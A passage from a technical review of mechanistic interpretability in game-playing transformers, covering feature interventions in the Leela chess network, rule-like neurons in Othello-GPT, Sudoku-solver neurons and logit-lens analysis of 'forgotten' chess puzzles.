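| Steer against the bishop features with a factor of −2 | 0.7% | −4.0 |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% | −1.4 |
| Cancel the own-pawn feature on g2 | 90.6% | +3.2 |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% | +3.3 |

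#### The bishop's protection

Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Without the bishop's protection, Qxh7+ would lose the queen. Cutting these three links lowered the move's probability by only 5.4 percentage points, far less than expected if BT4 relied on them alone. Most of the information must therefore reach the decision in some other way, perhaps through similar features in other layers or through the part of attention that the Lorsas did not reproduce.

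Steering with a factor of −2 did make the move's probability collapse, to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that several layers share the same function, and the three features do write in very similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97. But this intervention replaces the features' normal output with its opposite, which the later layers may never have received in training. The result therefore shows that strong steering in these directions can suppress the move, but not how much BT4 normally relies on them.

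A useful control would be to change the activations by the same amount in unrelated directions. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives a reason to include it. In a different chess transformer, changing the activations along a direction for pinned pieces (pieces that cannot move without exposing their king) altered the network's evaluation, but two controls, one of which used a placebo direction, made this result harder to interpret.

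#### The rook's missing defence

In the original position, a feature for squares that an opposing rook covers is correctly active on g7 and not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.3%. Three layer-1 features on h7 for the blocked rook and the attack near the king switched off, and a later feature for the queen's mating square weakened by 31.5%.

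This intervention is the most convincing because it uses a strength that the feature actually had elsewhere on the same board, and because both the direction of the effect and the kind of later feature that changed matched what the label implied. It shows that the rook's coverage counts against capturing on h7 in BT4's computation.

#### The pawn on g2

White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, yet cancelling the feature that detects it raised the probability of Qxh7+ to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect, which is good evidence that BT4 uses this feature to represent the pawn.

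It is much less clear why the pawn matters. Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 overvalues the safety the pawn provides. The pawn, they suggest, makes the queen on h3 look protected and the king look safe, and the network then chooses a cautious move. They found that cancelling the pawn feature weakened a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%. But steering against that queen-exchange feature, even with a factor of −2, raised Qxh7+ by only 3.6 points, compared with the 61.8 points they were trying to explain. It also raised Qxd7 by 2.0 points, whereas cancelling the pawn feature cut Qxd7 to 0.3%. A separate test of the king-safety explanation lowered fxg7+ by 3.2 points.

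The logit changes may have a simpler explanation. When the team cancelled the pawn feature, the logit of Qxh7+ rose by 1.5, while those of fxg7+ and Qxd7 fell by 3.1 and 4.2. Fxg7+ and Qxd7 let the game continue, so they may really be much worse without a pawn in front of White's king, while Qxh7+ is checkmate with or without the pawn. BT4 could then be judging its alternatives sensibly in both positions and failing only to rank an immediate checkmate above other attractive moves. An engine analysis of all three moves with and without the pawn would help to separate these explanations.

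#### Other positions

Lin and colleagues illustrate four more pathways, but their detailed interventions all concern the Qxh7+ position. One of the four involves the same knight sacrifice and rook checkmate as the running puzzle. That pathway includes rook-attack features on h4 and the black pawn's coverage of g6. A Lorsa feature in layer 14 carries information from h4 to g6, much as L12H12 does in the older Leela network.

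This adds detail to the case for look-ahead but doesn't settle it, because a network that recognised the whole combination as one pattern could have the same features. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work on any transformer but have applied it only to BT4.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin and colleagues also used the graphs to investigate whether BT4 evaluates its candidate moves together or separately. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. They call this ratio path overlap.

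| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features, out of 100 per move |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident (top two moves at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Undecided (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The last column gives the average overlap as a number of features. Even two moves by the same piece share only about a quarter of their most influential features, although all these overlaps are far above chance.

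Two further measures show how much the features affect one another. Path cohesion is the average proportional change in a later feature when the researchers cancel an earlier one in the same pathway. Path coupling is the same average for pairs of features from different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 processes its candidate moves in parallel, which fits the evidence from patching that Leela can represent two lines at once.

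Some of this separation may come from the design of the network and the measurements. The policy head computes each move's logit from two squares, so late features for moves on different squares need not interact much. If "most influential" means raising a move's probability the most, a feature that favours one of two leading moves will usually lower the other's probability, and the two sets will differ even if the same features determine which move is preferred. Repeating the comparison with logits and with absolute effects would show how much of the separation remains. Neither low overlap nor the patching evidence shows whether the network compares the moves.

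### Whether features improve on neurons

Using sparse features is justified only if they are better units of analysis than the network's own neurons. In BT4, they were easier to interpret. Three chess players rated how consistently a unit responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73, and MLP neurons 2.05.

Results from language models are less favourable. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. They tended to reappear in transcoders retrained from a different random start. The remaining features varied more between runs and poorly matched how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

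The two results may be compatible. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, while its weaker ones mix several meanings. The comparison therefore depends partly on which activations people look at. Retraining BT4's transcoders from a new random start and rebuilding the Qxh7+ pathway would be an informative next step. Features that appear in only one of the two versions would be a weak basis for explaining the move.

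## Detecting rules of thumb in individual neurons

Some of a network's own neurons follow a rule short enough to state in a sentence, so researchers don't always need sparse features to find units they can interpret. Othello-GPT has hundreds of such neurons. The standard version of this network learned to predict the next move in games of random legal moves, so its rules concern who owns each disc and where a player may move, not how to win. Othello-GPT is still good for developing the method, because a short program can compute the true board after every move and check each proposed rule against it.

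### Representing the board and using it

A rule such as "this square is legal because of that diagonal" needs a representation of the board. Linear probes failed to find one when discs were labelled black or white, but succeeded when they were labelled "mine" or "yours". Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues also used this method to remove discs. When they pushed an occupied square towards "empty", the predicted moves averaged 0.02 errors against the new legal moves, compared with 2.73 without the push.

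Memorisation can't explain the network's ability to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, which removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the remaining games made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time.

Smaller networks can contain a representation that does not affect their moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) studied Othello networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with a single attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes on one-layer networks read about 91% of squares correctly. But editing that representation did not shift the predictions towards the altered board. The edits did work in a network with four layers and one head per layer. In the full eight-layer network, edits to a single layer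 worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes there were 99.5% accurate.

A score of 91% may also be less impressive than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that researchers should compare every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs alone could reach. In Othello, guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gets 61.8%. Assuming that each disc still belongs to the player who placed it would give a stricter floor, and a one-layer network could work that out without tracking flips.

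### One neuron and its rule

Neuron L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1, counting layers from zero) is a clear example of a rule of thumb. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a research note from a 2024 project to reverse-engineer the network, describes the neuron as shifting B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when the last move was A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The four squares are adjacent in a line. The shift is towards "theirs" because any discs that the last move flipped now belong to the opponent of the player about to move.

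The rule makes sense because a move to A4 often captures discs along this line. But the neuron takes no account of who owned B4 and C4 before the move, which may have captured discs in another direction and left these two alone. The note compares the neuron with the true board in 50 games:

| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 | Effect on the board representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | active | correct |
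| Neither empty, at least one "mine" | 7 | active | wrong |
| At least one empty | 6 | inactive | none |

When the neuron was active, its prediction for both squares was correct in 37 of 44 games (84%). In the other seven, later layers corrected the mistake, and the probe's output for the affected squares settled on "mine" between layers 1 and 4.

The note also traces how the network computes the rule. A neuron in layer 0 becomes active when a player moves to A4, and it raises L1N421's activation. L0N377, also in layer 0, is active when A4 comes before B4 in the list of moves, and it lowers L1N421's activation by more. Three attention heads in layer 0 supply the information about B4. If a player has already moved there, the heads send L0N377 a strong negative signal, which keeps it inactive and lets L1N421 respond. The note doesn't trace how an empty C4 has the same effect.

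L1N421 alone has only a modest influence. In the position that led to its discovery, the network's representation of C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. The neuron contributed about 37% of that change, and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains 0.37 × 0.60, or roughly 22%, of the change. Two other neurons that shift the representation of several squares in the same line contributed another 30%. The note conjectures that the network builds its whole representation of the board from a great many rules like this one, but leaves testing this to later work.

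### Treating neurons as classifiers

The same 2024 project also examined how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, and here it could test many neurons at once. A move is legal in Othello if the square is empty and, in at least one direction, the new disc would enclose a line of the opponent's discs. For a square $s$, a direction $d$ and a number $k$ of enclosed discs, the rule is

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\,\bigvee_{k \ge 1}\Big[\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{theirs}(s+kd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(k+1)d)\Big]$$

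where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each choice of square, direction and number of discs gives one board pattern that is enough to make a move legal. The board has room for 1,036 of them.

The team treated each neuron as a binary classifier that is positive when its activation exceeds a threshold. They checked how well this predicted, across 60,000 positions, whether the board contained any of a chosen set of patterns. The F1 score was above 0.99 for 610 neurons. The team kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. Without that restriction, a neuron that is active in every position would count as a perfect detector of any set of patterns broad enough to cover every position.

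Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns at the 0.99 threshold, and 90.6% at 0.9. The true coverage may be higher, because the total includes 76 patterns for moves to the four centre squares, which hold discs from the start and so can never be played. If the team counted none of these as covered, the neurons covered about 779 of the 960 patterns that can occur, or 81%, at the 0.99 threshold.

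A high F1 score doesn't show what a neuron's output does, so the team also ablated the pattern neurons in positions that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the matching move's probability by 15%. So the last-layer neurons detect the same kind of pattern as the earlier ones but make the move less likely. The team suspects that this comes from the training target. The ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so the last layer may have to lower the probabilities of moves that earlier layers raised too much.

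Other neurons track the move number and depend little on which moves the players made. For example, neuron 18 in layer 0 is active only in some phases of the game. The move number helps predict which moves are legal, because corners and edges are out of reach in the first few moves and more likely to be legal near the end. This relationship is purely statistical, since no rule of Othello depends on the move number. The team did not work out how the network uses these neurons.

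### From a decision tree to a readable rule

The classifier method requires the researcher to guess the patterns first. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed that step by training a decision tree for each neuron. A decision tree predicts a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from 320 facts about the position: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty (192 facts), which square the last move was on (64), and which discs it flipped (64). Zhang later used similar trees on sparse features.

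Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games and limited them to a depth of four, so each prediction depends on at most four questions. A small invented example shows how to turn a tree into a rule. The numbers at the ends of the branches are predicted activations. The squares C0, D1, E2 and F3 lie on one diagonal.

```
Is D1 theirs?
  no  -> 0.02
  yes -> Is C0 empty?
           no  -> 0.03
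           yes -> Is E2 theirs?
                    yes -> Is F3 mine?
                             no  -> 0.10
                             yes -> 2.20
                    no  -> Is E2 empty?
                             yes -> 0.00
                             no  -> 2.50
```

Singh and colleagues first divide the end points into "on" and "off", using a standard method that picks the dividing line so that the values within each group vary as little as possible. In this tree, 2.20 and 2.50 are on and the rest are off.

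Next, the researcher writes down the answers that lead to each "on" value. The path to 2.50 is "D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is not theirs, E2 is not empty". A square that is neither theirs nor empty must be mine, so the last two conditions become "E2 is mine". The path to 2.20 needs no simplification. Joining the two paths with "or" gives the neuron's rule:

- C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, **or**
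- C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is theirs and F3 is mine.

This neuron would detect that C0 is a legal move that captures one or two discs along the diagonal. Its rule is an OR of ANDs. Writing rules in this form lets a researcher enter "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine" and get a list of all the neurons whose rules that pattern satisfies.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Two simpler methods, a sparse linear model and a classic rule-learning program, did worse. The depth limit makes some neurons look less rule-like than they are. A rule for capturing three discs needs five conditions (one empty square, three opponent discs and one of the player's own), which is more than any path in the tree can test.

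Another limit is that a tree can only find rules that use the listed facts. The 320 facts are enough to state the rules of Othello, but for a network trained to win, a researcher would have to add strategic facts, such as whether the opponent can reach a corner. The tree would miss any rule that depends on a fact the researcher didn't think of.

A neuron's weights provide a separate check on a rule. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a research blog post, compares the weights of neuron L5N415 with the probe directions for the board. The input weights favour positions where F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and the output weights mark F2 as legal. The comparison uses no statistics from games, and its result exactly matches one of the board patterns.

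#### Removing the neurons behind one pattern

If a tree's rule is right, removing the neuron should matter when its pattern makes the move legal, but not when a different pattern makes the same move legal. Singh and colleagues tested this on all 60 playable squares. For each, they chose two patterns of three squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column, at the same distance from the centre of the board. They picked one of the two at random and removed every neuron whose rule it satisfied. They then compared positions with only that pattern to control positions with only the other.

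The results were poor for the 12 squares next to the centre, so they also reported averages for the other 48:

| Effect of removing the neurons (48 squares) | Chosen pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases where the probability fell below 10% of its original value | 0.344 | 0.079 |
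| Share of cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The tenfold difference in the last row is good evidence that the neurons respond to a particular pattern and do not simply promote the square. But the researchers dropped the 12 squares after seeing their results, and with all 60 squares the difference is about fourfold (0.058 against 0.015). The other measures also show smaller differences.

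The effects are incomplete even for the chosen pattern. The move kept more than 1% of its original probability in about 92% of cases, and the network still nearly always ranked legal moves above illegal ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also help predict these moves. They had better results when they replaced the rule-based neurons in whole groups of layers with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas replacing the same neurons with their average activations caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

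### Copying colours and flipping discs

The trees describe one neuron at a time and use only the current board and the last move, so they leave out what attention heads do with information from earlier moves. Singh and colleagues give "flip" circuits as an example of what is left out, citing Maar's *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* (2025). Maar's results give good support for a copying mechanism in the attention heads, but not for a flipping mechanism in the neurons.

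Maar proposed that attention heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves. Most heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and their attention patterns hardly change from game to game. They usually give more weight to recent moves, and the colour signal is strongest at moves where the disc flipped. Adding up these signals therefore tends to give the disc's colour after its latest flip. In one game, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. At move 19, attention in layer 1 corrected the error, apparently by drawing on move 16, when the disc had flipped.

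Maar tested the idea by building a simplified version of the attention layers that could use only a few directions, including "mine", "yours" and "flipped". Across 64,000 games, it agreed with the real attention layers on the colour of 81.8% of occupied squares. Agreement varied by layer, move and square, and reached 97% for some combinations. Maar describes the proposal as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

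The flipping hypothesis was that individual neurons detect which discs a move has captured. Neuron L1N1411, for example, seemed to respond when a move at the far end of a diagonal flipped the discs between it and C2. Maar found neurons that matched many rules of this kind, then removed all the neurons in a layer except those whose rules applied to the current move. If the hypothesis were right, the layer should still have flipped the correct discs. The layer did no better than with every neuron removed, except in later layers, where many neurons matched and so remained.

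Maar considers this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons follow readable rules, and warns that the code may contain a bug. The test was also demanding, because it required the matching neurons to produce the full effect without any others. L1N421 supplied only about a third of one change on one square, which suggests that several neurons contribute to a change. Even so, the evidence for readable neurons is much stronger for predicting legal moves than for tracking the board.

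### A comparison with Sudoku

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found a tidier set of neurons in a network that solves Sudoku, a one-player puzzle in which every row, column and 3-by-3 box of a 9-by-9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The eight-layer network learned from the written-out steps of a solving program and solves 97.5% of new grids.

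The neurons respond to naked singles, which are empty cells where only one digit is still possible. If the grid so far is correct, filling in such a cell with that digit is always correct, so this is a sound deduction and not a rule of thumb. For each neuron in the last layer and each cell, the researchers compared the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one possible digit with its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons stood out. Each of them matched a single cell, with 71 cells having one neuron and the other 10 having two.

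An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount and has almost no effect on other cells, so it selects the cell and not the digit. Selecting the cell is enough because earlier layers have already put the correct digit ahead of the other eight in 98.77% of cases. This behavior also fits the training data. The solving program fills in all naked singles before doing anything else, so a network that imitates it has to identify which cells come next.

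Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the neurons on 1,000 grids with two naked singles. They took the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill and set each one to its average activation. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66. This control is stricter than the one in Othello because both measurements come from the same grid and the same run of the network.

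The study also shows that probing results depend heavily on choosing the right facts to probe for. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were always right in the middle layers. Much as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the network represented the board in terms of the game's rules rather than in the most obvious way.

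### Many heuristics or one parallel algorithm

The 2024 team's best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag" of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm. A good deal of evidence supports the heuristics view. The network doesn't apply L1N421's rule elsewhere on the board. The probe's reading of a square also often flips back and forth between layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up many rules that are each sometimes wrong.

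The network also seems to take shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found positions from about move 30 onward where the correct legal moves appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up after that, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours may sometimes be enough. But editing the network's internal board changed its predictions in this part of the game too, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit. The shortcuts therefore seem to exist alongside the slower method of working out the board first.

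The counterargument is that any algorithm looks like a bag of local rules when it runs in parallel. A programmer would find the legal moves with a few nested loops over every square and direction. A transformer can't loop within a single pass, so it has to make the same checks side by side, with separate neurons for separate squares. The formula for legal moves fits on one line but expands into 1,036 patterns. Someone who found those patterns one neuron at a time could easily mistake them for unrelated heuristics.

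#### The argument from uniform circuits

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, can make this argument precise. In this field, a circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical gates with a fixed number of inputs, so it can only handle problems of one size. An algorithm that works at every size, such as long addition, corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each size.

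If a family has one circuit for each input size and the circuits can differ arbitrarily, it could solve problems that no computer program can, because each circuit could have the answers for its size built in. Theorists rule this out by requiring the family to be uniform, which means that a single program can generate the circuit for any size. By analogy, a collection of local rules should count as an algorithm if a short description generates all of them.

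The legal-move patterns meet this standard, since the one-line formula generates them for a board of any size. So do the Sudoku neurons, which repeat one rule for each of the 81 cells. L1N421 isn't a piece of the exact algorithm, because it leaves out who owned B4 and C4 before the move and whether a disc of the right colour lay beyond them. A correct rule for captures would have to include these conditions. The two sides may therefore each be right about a different part of the network. Predicting legal moves looks like a parallel algorithm with some gaps, and tracking the board looks more like a bag of heuristics.

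The argument has two problems. First, Othello-GPT is a single network for a single board size, and every finite list of rules has some program that generates it, even if the program only prints the list. The argument therefore depends on how much shorter the program is than the list, and nobody has measured this for the neurons in Othello-GPT. Second, ordinary training doesn't require uniformity. The theory blog Computational Complexity (2025) compares a network's learned weights, which change whenever someone trains a larger model, to *nonuniform* circuits. Othello-GPT had to learn its rules for each square from examples of that square, so it could have learned a different method for each corner.

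The board representation, at least, follows a common scheme. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that they could reconstruct the separate probe directions from shared parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each colour, and a matrix that combines the two. The rules that use this representation could still vary from square to square. A researcher could test this by shifting a pattern across the board and checking whether the neurons for the shifted pattern have weights that correspond to those of the neurons for the original.

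#### What eight layers allow

Tracking the board is hard to do in parallel. The obvious method, replaying the game and updating the board after each move, takes up to 60 steps in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It can't avoid this by starting from the finished board for the previous move. If the network completes each board in layer 5, the slot for move 20 can't read the completed board for move 19 until layer 6, which is too late to finish its own board in layer 5. It has to use what the slot for move 19 contained after layer 4 or earlier, when some squares may still have been wrong.

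The network therefore needs information that is available early and probably right, and a rule like L1N421's provides it. If so, these heuristics may be close to the best method for a network of this shape, rather than a sign that training failed to find a better one.

However, nobody has shown that an exact method is impossible at this depth. Theorists often model neural networks roughly as constant-depth circuits whose gates compare a sum with a threshold. According to Computational Complexity, they cannot yet prove that such circuits are unable to solve even vastly harder problems when the circuit can be designed separately for each input size. For games of at most 60 moves, an exact shallow circuit exists if its size is unlimited. It is not known whether one could fit into Othello-GPT's 25 million parameters.

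The network's mistakes are compatible with both views. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and found that it grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The error rate of 0.01% counts only the network's top choice. A bag of heuristics might cover late positions poorly, but a parallel algorithm with too few layers would also make more errors as the list of moves gets longer.

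Sorting the illegal moves by cause would be more informative. If the network represents the board correctly but still favours an illegal move, the error comes from its rules for legality. If the move would be legal on the board that the probes read from the activations, those rules worked correctly and the error came from tracking the discs.

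## Reading the move each layer prefers, and why a correct one is dropped

In Othello-GPT, later layers correct the mistakes of earlier ones. In Leela, however, an intermediate layer sometimes favours the best move while the output does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by using the logit lens to read a move from every layer. The expanded version of that paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, also tests why it happens.

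### Using the output head early

The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's output layer to the vectors in its intermediate layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an early vector is an unfinished version of the final one, and the output layer may be able to decode it. Applying the lens to Leela means passing the vectors of all 64 squares after layer $k$ through the policy head, which gives the policy of layer $k$, written $\pi_k$. Leela needs all 64 vectors because different moves start and end on different squares, whereas a language model predicts the next word from a single vector.

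### Why Leela needs a changed lens

Many language models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. The stream itself stays a plain sum, so the lens only has to apply the network's final normalisation. Leela instead normalises the stream itself after every addition:

$$h' = \text{LN}(\alpha h + \text{attention}(h)), \qquad h^{\text{next}} = \text{LN}(\alpha h' + \text{MLP}(h'))$$

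LN subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies each of the 768 numbers by its own learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The constant $\alpha$, about 2.34, gives the existing content more weight than the addition.

A vector saved after layer 9 would still go through ten normalisations, two in each of the five remaining layers. Suppose one of its numbers has a scale of 0.8 in all ten and another has a scale of 1. By the end, the first has shrunk to about 11% of its original size relative to the second ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). A policy head applied directly to the saved vector would therefore give the first number about nine times too much weight.

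Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of the later attention and MLP layers to zero but keep the normalisations, so each remaining step becomes

$$h \rightarrow \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. They recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the shortened calculation. The constant $\alpha$ drops out, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels any overall scaling. They also remove the later biases, on the grounds that these are contributions from later layers. Keeping the biases changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

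The logit lens works better on some networks than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B in which it produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens fixes this by training a small translator for each layer. But the translators learn to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. The plain lens avoids this problem, but it misses information that the policy head can't decode.

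### Three phases of playing strength

Sandmann and colleagues had the policies of the different layers play each other. Each pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings, and each policy always chose its most probable move.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
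| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, gains only 89 points over the next five layers, and then climbs steeply. About 60% of the total gain comes after layer 11. When the researchers ran the same policies as bots on Lichess, the ratings followed a similar curve, rising in blitz games from 545 for the input to 2099 for the full network.

The last layers reorder the legal moves rather than only adding confidence to an earlier choice. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early layers' rankings of the moves correlated negatively with the final ranking. The correlation stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply.

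During the plateau, the middle layers could be preparing an answer that the lens can't show until L12H12, the attention head Jenner and colleagues identified, passes it to the first move's target square. The jump in strength at layer 12 fits this timing. However, L12H12 matters mainly for sacrifices, so it is unlikely to explain the whole jump in ordinary games.

### Captures and checks come first

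One puzzle that Leela solves follows the same pattern as the running example, with Black to move. The knight gives check on g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6. The table shows how the probabilities (in per cent) change with depth.

| After layer | Black's six captures, total | Queen to g1, check | Rook to h6 | Knight to g3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
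| 6 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 2.6 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 47.2 | 10.0 | 25.4 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 22.4 | 28.3 | 39.1 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 51.7 | 28.0 |
| 13 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 49.2 |
| 14 (output) | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 87.5 |

After one layer, nearly all the probability is on captures. By layer 10, the most probable move is a queen check that loses the queen. Both preferences look like rules of thumb, since captures and checks are often good moves and a network can recognise them without calculating the moves that follow.

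Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move at layer 12 threatens the king along the h column. But the same move also gives checkmate two moves later. If Leela represents that later move on h6, that representation might lead the policy head to assign a high probability to playing it now. This is speculation from one puzzle. Researchers could test it by checking whether the solution's third move, when it is already legal, often gets an unusually high probability around layer 12.

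### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves, so forgetting is fairly common among hard tactical positions. It also appears in four other Leela networks of different sizes.

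In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two turns by giving up the queen with a capture on f1.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

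The network ends up preferring two quiet queen moves, both of which leave Black losing.

This example also shows a weakness in the definition. The correct move is already the most probable after layer 0, where four queen captures share 98% of the probability. A layer that gives captures in general a high probability will sometimes rank the correct one first by luck, so if a later layer ranks it lower, the model has not necessarily discarded a solution it calculated. The change at layer 12 is better evidence of calculation, because the probability of the correct capture rises there while that of the losing capture on h2 falls sharply.

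#### Whether look-ahead still runs

The main look-ahead experiments give similar results on forgotten puzzles, as described earlier. To measure how common look-ahead is in these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues patched the third move's target square in the 5,597 puzzles suited to the test. They counted look-ahead as present if the effect on the correct move exceeded the effects of 95% of random-square patches. It was present in 85.9% of the puzzles by this standard.

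This shows that the later move still affects the correct move's score, but not that look-ahead produced the correct move at the intermediate layer. To test this, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still ranked first after layer 13. They cut attention links from the third move's target to the first move's target and checked whether the correct move dropped from first place.

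| What they cut | Correct move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

So the solution depends on look-ahead in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share is probably higher, since the information can take other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles, the correct move survived both cuts, so it could also have come from a heuristic.

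#### The last MLP

The correct move is ranked first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention part of layer 14. Only the last MLP and its normalisation follow, so they must displace the correct move in those 63.4%. Since an MLP doesn't mix squares, the information that leads it to demote the move must already be stored on individual squares. This narrows the search considerably, because the last MLP has only 1,024 neurons.

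#### The value head

When Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's value head to the position after each move, it favoured the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example above, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen takes on f1 and 0.3% after the queen goes to c8.

It would be wrong to conclude that one part of Leela knows the answer while another ignores it. The value head gets to see the position after the move, which amounts to one step of search. On the puzzle position itself it doesn't detect the win either:

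| Average prediction | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw, at the puzzle position | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss, at the puzzle position | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The two heads are in fact consistent with each other. If Leela played by its own policy, the value of a position should be the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely each move is:

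$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\, V(s \cdot m)$$

with every $V$ here measured from the point of view of the player to move in $s$. For the chance of winning in forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side comes to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the small probability that the policy still gives to the correct move.

### Measuring which moves a layer favours

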